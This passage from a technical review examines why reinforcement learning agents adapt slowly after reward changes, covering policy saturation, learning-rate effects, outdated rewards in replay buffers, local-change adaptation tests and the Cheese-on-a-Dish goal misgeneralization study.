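Anand and Precup scored their learners' predictions, but not their behavior, on more than the current reward. In the five-by-five grid with changing corner rewards, the agent moved at random and only had to estimate the value of each position. They measured the error of its estimates on the current task and on the other tasks.

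Right after a change, the estimates from ordinary learning had a large error on the current task because they still reflected the previous one. As that error fell, the error on the other tasks rose. The agent moved at random throughout, so its policy can't have caused the delay in adapting. A version that erased its estimates at every change also did badly, because it had to relearn everything.

The behavioral experiments used an environment from *Jelly Bean World* (2020), an infinite grid in which an agent collects some items and avoids others. The original experiments already swapped the reward every 100,000 steps, alternating between collecting jelly beans while avoiding onions and the reverse.

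Anand and Precup's version has red, blue and green items. The agent sees the 11×11 squares around it and moves up, down, left or right. Green items are always worth 0.1. One of the other two colors is worth +2 and the other −1, and these values swap every 150,000 steps. A run lasts 2.1 million steps, so it has 14 periods and 13 swaps. The basic agent gets no signal when a swap happens.

The red and blue items form large single-color patches, so an agent that has been harvesting red is likely to be in a red patch when collecting red starts to subtract a point. It may then have to travel before it sees much blue. Although only the reward changes, what the agent has to do next depends partly on where it is.

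The baseline is a DQN agent with a small replay buffer of 8,000 transitions, which takes a random action 10% of the time. Anand and Precup compared it with a method that splits each value estimate into two parts:

Q(s, a) = permanent Q(s, a) + transient Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s. The agent chooses actions by the sum. At every step, it trains the transient network to supply whatever the permanent one is missing:

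transient target = reward + γ × best next Q − permanent Q(s, a)

Every 10,000 steps, the algorithm moves the permanent network's output slightly toward the sum of the two networks' outputs, then multiplies the transient network's weights by λ. The tested values of λ were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. Recent learning therefore fades unless the agent keeps relearning it or it has been transferred to the permanent network. In the main comparison, each of the two networks has half as many parameters as the DQN network.

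This should help after a swap because the agent has less to correct. A DQN agent that has learned that picking up red is worth +2 must lower its estimate by 3 when red drops to −1. Averaged over both kinds of period, red is worth (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, so an agent that starts from the average has to correct by only 1.5. Anand and Precup prove that the permanent estimate converges to the average over tasks, and that starting from this average gives the lowest expected squared error. The proofs cover estimates stored in a table and tasks drawn independently at random, so they don't strictly apply to networks or to two alternating tasks.

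They tuned the learning rates on three seeds over 1.5 million steps. These were the best results:

| Agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Permanent and transient networks | 0.268 |
| DQN with a separate output layer for each task | 0.247 |
| DQN | 0.192 |
| DQN with a buffer of 250,000 transitions | 0.055 |

In the full 30-seed runs, the permanent and transient networks again did best. DQN needed many samples after each swap to overcome its old estimates, and its reward declined over the run.

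Reward per step does not show how an agent earned it. Leaving green items aside, an average of 0.2 could come from three quite different agents:

- One picks up a paying item every ten steps and avoids the costly color.
- One grabs everything, at a rate of one red and one blue item every five steps.
- One never stops collecting red, at a rate of one item every 2.5 steps, and so earns 0.8 per step while red pays and loses 0.4 per step while it costs.

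A plot of reward over time would reveal the agent that only collects red, because its reward turns negative in every other period, but it would not distinguish the selective agent from the one that collects everything. That distinction matters because the permanent network alone should value both colors at about +0.5, which favors picking up everything. The method's advantage over DQN could therefore come from switching faster or from hedging better by collecting both colors.

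Counting the items can separate these cases, and Anand and Precup do plot how many of each color every algorithm collected in each period. Such counts give both returns directly. When blue pays,

new-reward return = 2 × blue − red + 0.1 × green

old-reward return = 2 × red − blue + 0.1 × green

In such a period, a persistent agent would collect many red items and few blue ones, a poorly fitted agent would collect few of both, and a recovered agent would collect many blue and few red. Many of both would suggest that the agent doesn't discriminate. However, Anand and Precup discuss their results in terms of reward per step and do not use the counts to separate persistence from poor fit in DQN's slow recoveries. Totals for a whole period would also hide the order of events. An agent that chases red for 50,000 steps and blue for the next 100,000 can have the same totals as one that mixes the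 colors throughout, so shorter counting windows would be better.

The experiment does change the reward, but it doesn't measure plasticity. Anand and Precup suspect that a small network in a complex environment may lose plasticity, and one of their results fits that idea. A DQN network with twice as many parameters started slowly, then caught up with their method and showed no decline in a run of 6 million steps. But the larger network could also have done better because it had more room to store conflicting values for the two tasks. In the table-based case, their method is equivalent to ordinary learning that starts from the permanent estimates, so all of its advantage there comes from a better starting point rather than a greater ability to learn.

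Other studies in this environment also rely on average reward. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes green items worth +1 and red ones −1, inverts the reward at intervals, and compares algorithms by their average reward after the first inversion. An agent that only ever collected green items would average zero over an equal number of normal and inverted periods, the same as an agent that collected nothing. *Position* (2024), which uses the −1 and +2 rewards to study the tuning of learning algorithms, reports average reward over windows of 1,000 steps.

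### A wrong objective under an unchanged reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained policies on a fixed reward and scored them on two rewards. In their game Cheese on a Dish, a mouse gets +1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training mazes the cheese lies on a dish, so a mouse that heads for the dish does just as well. The two goals conflict only when the cheese and dish are apart, in mazes the paper calls distinguishing levels. Touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first in these mazes gets nothing.

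When distinguishing levels were rare in training, PPO agents did well in ordinary mazes but earned little true reward in distinguishing ones. To rule out incompetence, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the agents on a reward for reaching the dish, which was never used in training. The agents scored high on this reward where they scored low on the true one, so they were still navigating well, but to the dish.

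A high average on the training mazes can't rule this out. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only one maze in a thousand separates the goals, an agent that always goes for the dish loses at most 0.001 on average. N would have the same problem after a reward change that leaves most mazes unaffected. A designer should therefore calculate both scores on mazes where the old and new rewards conflict.

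Training for longer helped only when distinguishing levels were common enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps in most experiments but extended some runs on Cheese on a Dish to 1,500 million, with three seeds. When 1 in 1,000 levels was a distinguishing level, the agents still went for the dish after 200 million steps but gradually corrected this with further training. At smaller shares, even after 1,500 million steps, agents did worse than most agents trained for 200 million steps with a different method, which selects mazes where the agent falls far short of the best possible score.

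The agents with the rarer conflicts may have seen too few of them to lose their preference for the dish, so its persistence does not show that it had become entrenched. At a share of 1 in 1,000, agents began to improve after 200 million steps, which included about 200,000 in distinguishing levels. At 1 in 10,000, agents had taken only about 150,000 steps in such levels by the end of their runs of 1,500 million steps.

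The preference also depended on how prominent the dish was. The main experiments represented the dish in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese in only one, to encourage the wrong goal. When the dish and the cheese had one layer each, agents were less likely to go for the dish. In a color swap, a preference for blue might likewise persist because blue is easier to see, so it is worth running the experiment both from blue to red and from red to blue.

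After a real reward change, an agent can encounter the conflict in every episode and should need far fewer steps to correct itself, provided it tries red objects at all. The designer should therefore record how often the agent has experienced an outcome whose reward changed, alongside N and O.

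## Slow unlearning caused by the policy and value updates

An agent that stores its policy in a table has no network to lose plasticity, but the way its updates work can still make it slower to change its behavior the longer it has trained. Deep agents that use the same updates have the same problem. Most of the evidence comes from calculations and small tests with changing payoffs, which did not measure plasticity. The one exception, a study of robots, examines plasticity but changes the physics, not the reward.

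### Why a confident policy barely moves

Suppose an agent in the maze reaches a junction where it can go for a blue object or a red one. It stores a preference number (a logit) for each, θ₁ for blue and θ₂ for red, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p = probability of blue = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂)

If blue is worth q₁ and red is worth q₂, the agent earns p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₂ on average. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change each logit in proportion to how much the average reward would rise with it. The slope of p with respect to θ₁ is p(1 − p), so one update with learning rate η gives

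change in θ₁ = η × p(1 − p) × (q₁ − q₂)

and changes θ₂ by the same amount in the opposite direction.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.005 when p is 0.995, and about 0.0005 when p is 0.9995. When the designer swaps the rewards, q₁ − q₂ changes sign but p(1 − p) stays the same. The update now points in the right direction, but it is about 50 times smaller at p = 0.995, and 500 times smaller at p = 0.9995, than at p = 0.5. In this state, called policy saturation, the policy gives nearly all its probability to one action, so the agent rarely tries the others and the policy hardly changes.

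The formula assumes that the agent has the correct values of both actions. An agent that learns only from the actions it takes has the same average update per visit to the junction, but that average comes from rare, large updates. If only red is rewarded after the swap, going for blue earns nothing and, in the simplest version of the method, causes no update. Going for red causes a large update, but an agent with p = 0.995 goes for red only about once in 200 visits, and an agent with p = 0.9995 about once in 2,000.

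### How long unlearning takes

Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, calculated how long an agent takes to undo its training in this two-action setting. The agent makes n updates with the first action worth 1 and the second worth 0. The values then swap, and the question is how many further updates bring the first action's probability back to where it started. Their Theorem 6 gives the answer for three kinds of update with a constant learning rate:

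- Policy gradient needs more than n updates.
- The cross-entropy update needs at most 2 + (1/η) log(1 + 2ηn).
- Direct parametrization needs n or 1/η rounded up, whichever is smaller.

The cross-entropy update treats the action with the highest current value as the correct one and trains the policy to choose it. Each logit moves by η times the probability the policy still gives to the wrong action, so the steps are close to η when the policy is confidently wrong and very small when it is already right. Direct parametrization stores the probabilities themselves and moves them back to the nearest valid ones after each update. Once an action's probability reaches 1, further training can't raise it, so it doesn't add to what must later be unlearned.

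Policy gradient has no such asymmetry. Its updates get smaller as the policy becomes more confident, and unlearning has to reverse the change in the logits with the same small updates. Returning to even odds from a difference g between the two logits takes about (g + sinh g)/η updates. For large g, sinh g is about half of e^g, so each extra unit of g multiplies the number of updates by almost 2.7.

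These are the results of working through the updates for η = 0.1, starting from even odds:

| | 1,000 training updates | 10,000 training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favored action, policy gradient | 0.995 | 0.9995 |
| Updates to undo, policy gradient | 1,004 | 10,007 |
| Updates to undo, cross-entropy | about 31 | about 43 |
| Theorem's upper limit for cross-entropy | 55 | 78 |
| Updates to undo, direct parametrization | 10 | 10 |

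With cross-entropy, the probability is still a fraction of a percentage point above one half after 31 updates and falls below it on the 32nd. The cross-entropy policy reaches almost the same probabilities as the policy gradient policy, 0.995 and 0.9995, so its faster return to one half isn't due to a less confident starting point.

The extra 9,000 training updates raised the favored action's probability by less than half a percentage point. The two agents' scores would be almost the same, but the agent with the extra updates takes ten times as long to retrain.

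A fresh agent starting at even odds needs about 66 policy gradient updates to give red a probability of 90%. The agent trained on blue for 1,000 updates needs about 1,070, and the one trained for 10,000 needs about 10,070. Scoring them on both rewards would show that this delay is persistence, because the agent with 1,000 updates of training still goes for blue more than 90% of the time during its first 930 or so updates after the swap. Adaptation time alone would make both trained agents seem to have lost a great deal of plasticity.

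The calculation also suggests a simple test for saturation. Halving both logits at the swap keeps the agent's preference for blue but lowers the probability of choosing blue from 0.9995 to about 0.98. The agent then needs about 260 updates to return to even odds instead of 10,007. In a network, the designer can halve the logits by halving the weights and biases of the policy's final layer. If the agent then adapts quickly, saturation caused much of the delay.

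The theorem covers a single state, exact values and one logit per action. Laroche and Tachet des Combes exclude policies with more parameters than necessary, which rules out most neural networks. In a network, training on one state also changes the policy in others, which could speed up or slow down unlearning. Many deep agents also get an entropy bonus for keeping their policy random, which limits saturation. With values of 1 and 0 and a bonus weight of c, the logit difference settles at 1/c. A weight of 0.2 would cap it at 5, but 0.01 would cap it only at 100, far above the value of about 7.6 that the agent reaches after 10,000 updates.

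### Decaying learning rates and chained decisions

Designers often lower the learning rate during training. Theorem 7 covers the case where update t uses a learning rate of η₁/√t. Policy gradient then needs at least 3n − 4√n + 1 more updates to undo the first n. The learning rates of the first n updates add up to about 2η₁√n. The rates of the updates that undo them must add up to at least as much, and because these later rates are smaller, this takes until about update 4n.

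The other two methods also become slower. With η₁ = 0.1 and 10,000 training updates, the theorem gives a minimum of 29,601 updates for policy gradient, and maximums of about 5,000 for cross-entropy and 2,300 for direct parametrization. All three bounds now grow with training length, the last two roughly with its square root.

If the learning rate decays on a schedule, the old agent could learn more slowly than a fresh agent only because the fresh agent would normally start with a high rate while the old one continues with a low rate. The designer can avoid this by restarting the old agent's schedule when the reward changes. Learning can also slow down without a schedule, because the agent updates less for states it rarely visits. For example, an agent that has learned to avoid the red part of a maze makes few updates there.

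Theorem 8 considers an agent that makes a series of two-way choices, where the right action at each one looks better only after the agent has corrected the next one. Until then, the agent keeps training on the wrong action and has more to undo later. This delay roughly doubles with each choice, so policy gradient needs at least 2^(n−1) updates for n choices. That is 512 updates for 10 choices and 524,288 for 20. Direct parametrization with η = 0.1 needs at most 91 and 191, respectively.

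For cross-entropy, the theorem guarantees a limit on the number of updates that grows only slightly faster than in proportion to the number of choices, but with an enormous constant. At η = 0.1, the limit for 10 choices is about 28 million updates, and it is below the policy gradient minimum only with 28 or more choices. Laroche and Tachet des Combes call the setting a thought experiment that makes things look worse than they are, since real updates wouldn't flip one after another like this and the rewards would have to be exponentially large.

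Their experiments are more realistic, though still tabular. In one, the agent walks along a chain of states and can jump off at any point for an immediate reward, but walking to the end gives a larger one. The agent tends to learn to jump off at first, and then has to unlearn this one state at a time, starting from the far end. With enough exploration, policy gradient was much slower than the other two methods to find the better policy, and the gap widened as the chain grew. The action that looked best changed as the agent learned more about later states, although the reward stayed the same throughout.

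Fast unlearning also has a drawback. In randomly generated environments with 100 states and unpredictable transitions, the cross-entropy updates did worst unless half of the policy updates used data from a separate exploring agent. Cross-entropy updates depend only on which action currently has the highest estimated value, not on how much higher it is, so a small error in the estimates can reverse them. The researchers left tests with neural networks to future work.

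### A useless third action

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) shows the same weakness in matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The player under study wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so the switch works like a color swap. After each round, the player under study sees the reward each action would have earned, so a lack of exploration can't be the cause of slow adaptation.

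The researchers measured regret, the difference between what the player earned and what the best single action would have earned over the whole game. Over T rounds, always playing tails earns 0.6T − 0.4T = 0.2T. Hedge, an older algorithm that applies softmax to each action's total payoff, had nearly constant regret however long the game was. The regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly with the square root of T. When the researchers added a third action that always loses, softmax policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to T, even though they tuned the learning rate separately for each game length.

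With several actions, the policy gradient update for action a is

change in logit of a = η × π(a) × (payoff of a − average payoff)

where π(a) is the action's probability. Suppose that just after the switch the player gives heads a probability of 0.98 and the other two actions 0.01 each. Its average payoff is then −0.98. Leaving out η, the updates are:

| Action | Probability | Payoff | Policy gradient update | Update without π(a) |
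|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.98 | −1 | −0.0196 | −0.02 |
| Tails | 0.01 | +1 | +0.0198 | +1.98 |
| Forfeit | 0.01 | −1 | −0.0002 | −0.02 |

Tails is far better than average, but its low probability makes its update 100 times smaller. Heads is only slightly worse than average, because heads makes up almost all of the average.

A rough calculation for a nearly certain player shows why the useless action is so harmful. With only heads and tails, undoing the first phase takes about as long as the phase itself, 0.4T rounds. The player wins for 0.4T rounds, loses for 0.4T and wins the last 0.2T, which earns about as much as always playing tails. With the third action, two actions do worse than heads in the first phase, and the lead of heads over tails grows 1.5 times as fast as it later shrinks. Undoing that lead takes about 0.6T rounds, all that remain after the first phase.

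The correction by Hennes and colleagues removes the factor π(a) from the update. The corrected algorithm adjusts the logits directly, in proportion to how much better each action is than average, without differentiating the softmax. In a network, this takes a one-line code change. For a single state stored in a table, the algorithm is identical to Hedge.

This fixes the problem with the third action, but unlearning still takes longer after longer training. In Laroche and Tachet des Combes's two-action test, the corrected update would widen the gap between the logits by η each time and later narrow it by η each time, so undoing n updates would take exactly n updates. The policy would also saturate much more. After 1,000 updates with η = 0.1, the logits would differ by 100, and an agent that had to learn by sampling would almost never try the other action. Hennes and colleagues suggest blocking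 any update that would take a logit outside a fixed range, to avoid numerical problems. This would also limit how long unlearning takes.

They also tested the method with neural networks on two small versions of poker and on a bidding game called Goofspiel. The reward changed sign every 330,000 learning iterations, and training continued without resetting the policy. Over 40 random initializations per game, the corrected method approached equilibrium (the point where neither player can gain by changing strategy) faster than policy gradient and ended closer to it. Since both methods used the same kind of network, the difference came from the update rule. But they did not train fresh networks on the later rewards for comparison, so it is unclear whether the networks had also lost plasticity.

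### How fast old values fade

Agents that choose actions by estimated value behave differently. With a constant step size α, an agent updates its estimate V of an action's value after each reward:

V ← V + α(reward − V)

After k more updates, (1 − α)^k of the old estimate remains. With α = 0.1, half of it is gone after 7 updates and 99% after 44. How long the agent trained beforehand makes no difference, provided the estimate had settled.

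An agent that averages all the rewards it has received from an action unlearns more slowly the longer it has trained. If an action gives a reward of 1 on its first 1,000 tries and 0 after that, the average falls to 0.5 after 1,000 unrewarded tries and to 0.1 after 9,000. A step size that shrinks during training has a similar effect.

Rare exploration delays both kinds of agent. Suppose blue still gives a reward of 0.5 after the change, while red's reward rises from 0 to 1. The agent's estimate for blue soon settles at 0.5, so it keeps choosing blue. With α = 0.1, it must try red 7 times before red's estimate exceeds 0.5, which takes about 280 steps if it tries red once every 40 steps. This delay doesn't grow with training length if the exploration rate is fixed, but many designers lower that rate as training proceeds.

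A value-based agent can also use softmax, by dividing its value estimates by a temperature and treating the results as logits. It is then less prone to saturation than a policy gradient agent, because its estimates stop growing once they are accurate. If the estimates lie between −1 and 1 and the temperature is 0.5, the worst action's probability is at least about 2% of the best action's.

Chalmers and Luczak (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, tested this kind of agent on a choice between seven options with different chances of reward. The chances rotated every 100 steps, so the best option stopped giving rewards. When it could tune its step size, the conventional agent usually used a value between 0.7 and 1.5, far higher than normal. The large step size let it abandon the previously best option quickly, but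 also made it settle on a worse option after a lucky reward.

Their alternative multiplies each value update by the probability of the action taken, the factor that Hennes and colleagues remove from policy gradient. Here the factor helps the agent abandon its preferred action, which has a high probability, so its value estimate falls at nearly full speed when its reward drops. In policy gradient, the same factor multiplies the difference between the action's reward and the average reward, and this difference is close to zero for the preferred action. The alternative adapted better than the conventional agent when there were few actions, but worse when there were many, because it took too long to settle on a new one. The experiment shows that the step size matters, but it doesn't test the effect of training length because all the periods lasted 100 steps.

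In *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Anand and Precup (2026) changed only the sizes of the rewards. Their agent starts in the middle of a chain of seven states, with a goal at each end, and moves left or right with a 10% chance of going the wrong way. Both goals always give some reward, but the amounts change every 50 episodes. The value estimates are weighted sums of four fixed features of each state, so there are no hidden units that could go dormant.

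An agent that continued ordinary Q-learning (the method underlying DQN) after each change adapted slowly because it had to unlearn its old value estimates. The fastest agent adjusted within five episodes. It combined permanent and transient estimates, as in the researchers' 2023 method, but used different features for each. It was also told when the reward changed, and its transient estimate relied on a single feature chosen to correlate with the reward, advantages that a designer might not have elsewhere. When both estimates used all four features, the agent failed to learn a useful policy in the first 50 episodes and later adapted slightly more slowly.

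The agent that erased its weights at every change, which serves as the fresh agent in this comparison, was the slowest. The continued learner's outdated value estimates slowed it down compared with a better design, but overall they helped more than they hurt.

### The width of a robot's policy

Robots usually have a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push each joint. A PPO agent commonly samples these from a normal distribution whose mean comes from a network and whose standard deviation σ is a separate learned parameter. As σ shrinks, the agent tries only actions close to the mean, so it explores little, much like a saturated softmax policy.

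However, a narrow bell curve gets large, unstable updates, whereas a narrow softmax policy gets updates that are too small. For an action a and a center μ, the slope of the log-probability with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². A typical action lies about σ from the center, so the slope is about 1/σ, which is around 1 when σ is 1 and around 100 when σ is 0.01.

Grieco and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the size of PPO's gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ as σ approaches zero. They also show that the curvature of the loss grows roughly in proportion to 1/σ² and becomes concentrated in a limited number of directions. Other researchers have treated such changes as signs or causes of lost plasticity. To check the theory, Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm and reset σ to its initial value every 500 iterations. Across 30 seeds, the gradient grew slightly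 faster than 1/σ, and the curvature grew at about the predicted rate.

They then repeated the ant experiment in which the floor's friction changes every 2 million steps. Standard PPO collapsed as σ shrank, while the methods that prevented the collapse also kept σ larger. To test whether σ was the cause, the researchers changed only σ in standard PPO, making it follow the same course as in one of the successful methods, which combines retuned optimizer settings with a penalty on large weights. The ant then did about as well as with that method. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² also prevented the collapse, but the ant's reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods, so stable updates were not enough for it to adapt.

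In another test, the researchers trained a simulated arm for 5,000 iterations and then locked one of its joints. Agents whose σ was reset to 1.0 at that point adapted much better than agents that kept their narrow policies, even when the latter got an entropy bonus. The reset also helped on a real arm, where the mean score over 50 targets was 0.045 with the reset and about −0.01 without it.

These experiments show that a policy that explores too little can be mistaken for a network that learns badly. Resetting σ left the weights that compute the policy's mean action unchanged, so those weights could still learn the new task. Someone who measured only the gradients and the curvature could have concluded that the network was damaged. The tests changed the physics, by altering friction or locking a joint, and nobody has repeated them with a changed reward. A designer who retrains a PPO robot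 on a new reward should still record σ throughout and include a run that resets only σ when the reward changes.

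## Stored experience that still carries the old reward

When the reward function changes, transitions already in the replay buffer keep their old rewards. An agent such as DQN or SAC continues to learn from those rewards until the transitions leave the buffer, which can slow its adaptation even if its network hasn't lost plasticity. PPO doesn't have this problem because it trains only on fresh data.

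### How old transitions keep teaching the old reward

Suppose a DQN agent's buffer is full when the designer swaps the rewards for blue and red objects. At every step after the swap, a new transition replaces the oldest one, and the agent trains on a random batch from the whole buffer. When the batch includes an old transition in which the agent picked up a blue object, the target still includes the stored reward of +1, so the update pushes the estimate for blue back toward its old value.

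If the buffer holds C transitions, the share with old rewards t steps after the reward changes is 1 − t/C, until it reaches zero. In a buffer of 1,000,000, 90% of transitions still carry the old reward after 100,000 steps, as do about 29 transitions in a batch of 32. Replacing all the old transitions takes a million steps, compared with 8,000 steps for a buffer of 8,000.

In the meantime, the network gets contradictory targets for the same event. Training that minimizes squared error settles on their average:

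estimated reward = f × old reward + (1 − f) × new reward

Here f is the fraction of stored examples of that event that carry the old reward. If f is the same for both colors, the agent values blue at f and red at 1 − f, so it prefers blue until f falls below one half. With the large buffer, that takes 500,000 steps. Around that point the two estimates are nearly equal, so the agent may pick up both colors without preferring either. A designer would see persistence followed by something like poor fit, both caused by the stored data.

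In practice, f depends on what the agent does. Suppose it collected 11 blue objects and 1 red one per 100 steps before the swap, and collects 6 of each afterward. After 100,000 steps with the new rewards, the large buffer contains 9,000 old red pickups and 6,000 new ones, so red's estimate has risen to 0.4. For blue, it contains 99,000 old pickups and 6,000 new ones, so the estimate is still 0.94. The fewer blue objects the agent collects after the swap, the fewer examples it has of blue giving no reward.

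This arithmetic may explain why DQN did so much worse with a buffer of 250,000 transitions than with one of 8,000 in Anand and Precup's 2023 experiment, where the values of red and blue items swap every 150,000 steps. Once the larger buffer is full, 60% of its transitions have the wrong values for the first 100,000 steps after each swap, because the transitions it deletes in that time come from the period before last, when the values were the same as they are now. The wrong share then falls to 40% by the next swap. If both colors are equally common in the data, the agent rates the lower-reward color above the higher-reward one for 125,000 of every 150,000 steps.

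### The same agent with three buffers

Luo measured how stored data affected DQN on Catch by giving it three different buffers. The original had room for 100,000 transitions, so it wasn't full when the reward changed, 87,000 interactions into the 174,000-interaction run. Assuming one stored transition per interaction, old data made up more than half of its contents for the next 50,000 interactions, and still 13% at the end of the run. The second had room for 28,672 transitions, the same as the buffer of Disco103, the learned update rule in the comparison. The third was as large as the original but was emptied when the reward changed.

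The table shows DQN's average score after the change, which is the area under its learning curve divided by the length of the period. Disco103's lead is its average minus DQN's, calculated for each seed.

| DQN's buffer | DQN, actions reversed | Disco103's lead | DQN, reward relocated | Disco103's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, kept | 0.049 | +0.516 | 0.050 | +0.484 |
| 28,672, kept | 0.656 | −0.090 | 0.453 | +0.070 |
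| 100,000, emptied at the change | 0.881 | −0.315 | 0.622 | −0.090 |

With its original buffer, DQN looked far less adaptable than Disco103 after the action reversal, but it did slightly better than Disco103 when the buffers had equal capacity. With 18 seeds per condition, the confidence intervals for all six leads exclude zero. Because Disco103 kept its old data while DQN lost its own, the −0.315 is better read as a measure of how much the old data had hurt DQN than as a fair comparison. When nothing changed, DQN averaged 0.93 with each of the three buffers, so emptying the buffer had no benefit in itself.

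After the action reversal, all 18 runs with an emptied buffer reached a score of 0.8, in about 10,000 interactions on average. Only one of the 18 runs that kept the original buffer reached that score. DQN's network could evidently learn the reversed controls quickly, but someone who saw only the runs with the original buffer could easily have concluded that the network had lost its plasticity.

The action reversal didn't change the reward, but it made stored transitions misleading in a similar way. They recorded that "left" moves the paddle left, which was no longer true. After a reward change, only the recorded rewards are wrong. In both cases the agent computes its targets from outdated information. The damage should be smaller after a reward change, because in Catch only the last transition of each round has a reward.

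The runs with a relocated reward fit this. DQN again improved with less old data, but it overtook Disco103 only when its buffer was emptied, and only on average score. Even then, DQN reached 0.8 in only 14 of 18 runs. If each failure counts as the full 87,000 interactions, DQN took about 63,000 on average, compared with 44,000 for Disco103. So something other than old data was also holding DQN back. By then it took a random action only 5% of the time, so it may have explored too little, but Luo's data don't rule out a problem in the network.

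### A change the agent sees in only one place

In Luo's experiments, the agent can encounter the new reward anywhere it goes. In the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, the agent encounters the change in one small area and is then tested on how it behaves everywhere else. Van Seijen and colleagues introduced the test in 2020, based on a method from neuroscience, and Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified it in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). It is meant for model-based agents, which learn to predict the next state and reward and use the predictions to plan. Such an agent should be able to work out that a distant goal is no longer worth travelling to.

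The environment has two goals, T1 and T2. Reaching T1 gives a reward of 4 before the change and 1 after it. T2 always gives 2, and nothing else gives any reward. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The full test has three phases, and the agent gets no signal when one ends:

1. Training episodes start anywhere, and T1 gives 4. From most places, the agent should go to T1.
2. T1 now gives 1, and every training episode starts inside the zone around it. The agent experiences the new reward but can't go anywhere else.
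3. Training episodes start anywhere again, and T1 still gives 1.

By the end of Phase 2, an adaptive agent would head for T2 from any starting point outside the zone, even though it hasn't left the zone since the change.

The original version scored only Phase 3. Researchers paused learning at intervals, started the agent between the two goals, and recorded how often it reached the better one within a time limit. The LoCA regret was the total shortfall from a perfect record, and a regret of zero meant that the agent had adapted before Phase 3 began. But the result depended on the time limit and the starting area, and even the best policy sometimes reaches the wrong goal when movement is partly random. Wan and colleagues instead average the agent's return over starting points across the whole environment and compare it with the best policy's. An agent is adaptive if it gets close to the best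 return in Phases 1 and 2, and non-adaptive if it does so only in Phase 1. If it fails Phase 1, the test is inconclusive. Wan and colleagues use Phase 3 to check for simpler faults, such as a learning rate that has decayed too far for the agent to learn any new reward.

An agent can fail this test even without a buffer or a network. Wan and colleagues compared three model-based agents that store everything in tables. All three learned Phases 1 and 3 well, but only the one that used its model to re-evaluate randomly chosen locations adapted in Phase 2. The second re-evaluated only its current location, so its values outside the zone never changed. The third predicted two steps ahead as if it would keep following its old policy.

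Sarsa(λ), a conventional model-free agent, earned more in Phase 2 than the two model-based agents that failed, because it still went to T1 and collected a reward of 1 while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Judged only by the new reward, the agent that kept its old behavior looked better than the agents whose models fit poorly.

Deep model-based agents also performed poorly. Wan and colleagues report that MuZero had failed the original test. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which received images as input, on a simulated two-jointed arm that must reach one of two targets. One version of each agent kept all its data, while the other emptied its buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. Neither version of either agent adapted in Phase 2. In Phase 3, the agents that had kept their data still performed poorly, even though they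 could now go everywhere. This last result is the most relevant to an ordinary reward-change experiment, where the agent can move freely from the start.

### Why large and small buffers both fail

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), a version of DreamerV2 with a large buffer still predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 at the end of Phase 2, when the true value was 1. The averaging formula gives 2.5 when half of the stored examples of T1 are old. Ignoring distance, T1 looks better than T2 until fewer than a third of the stored T1 examples are old.

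With a small buffer, DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 but had forgotten the reward at T2. In Phase 2, all new transitions come from the zone around T1, and they had replaced everything else in the buffer. The network then lost what it had learned about the rest of the environment, which is catastrophic forgetting.

An intermediate buffer size doesn't solve the problem. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also tested deep Dyna-Q, which trains its value network on transitions predicted by a learned model, in a grid world with 256 distinct states. With buffers of 900,000 and 1.8 million transitions, it got close to the best return in Phase 2 but then declined. They attribute the decline to the deletion of Phase 1 data, but the larger buffer kept every transition, so in that case the old data must have become too small a share of each batch. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive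 Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) treats this as a separate difficulty, in which random batches bias the model toward whatever is most common in the buffer.

### Removing old data only near new data

To solve this, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues use a buffer with local forgetting. When a new transition arrives, the algorithm finds all stored transitions that started in similar states. If their number has reached a set limit, it deletes the oldest before storing the new one. With a limit of 100, a neighborhood is therefore free of old rewards after 100 new visits, while data from places the agent hasn't visited lately stay in the buffer.

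The algorithm needs a measure of similarity between states. Early in training, while the agent moves at random, a separate network learns to place states close together if they are one action apart and farther apart otherwise. This network then stays fixed.

With local forgetting, deep Dyna-Q adapted in Phase 2 in both the grid world and a task with a car on a hill. In the car task it stored about 30,000 transitions, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer. PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences, so the researchers couldn't delete single transitions. Instead, they blanked out the outdated rewards and kept the rest of each sequence so the agents could still learn how the arm moves. Both agents then adapted, and DreamerV2's prediction for T1 fell to about 1. Changing how the agents managed their data was enough to fix the failure, so lost plasticity is an unlikely explanation,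 although nobody measured plasticity directly.

The researchers tested the method only in environments where random movement is enough to explore. The method also removes old rewards only from areas the agent visits. In the blue and red maze, an agent that stopped visiting areas full of blue objects would keep the outdated rewards from those areas.

Alver and colleagues divide the data by reward instead. Their agent groups states into clusters, which in these tests were always T1, T2 and everything else. Each cluster has its own list of stored transitions and its own reward predictor. When the agent receives an unexpected reward in a cluster, it clears that cluster's list and retrains only that cluster's predictor. This was much faster than local forgetting. A version in which the clusters share one network needed about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent.

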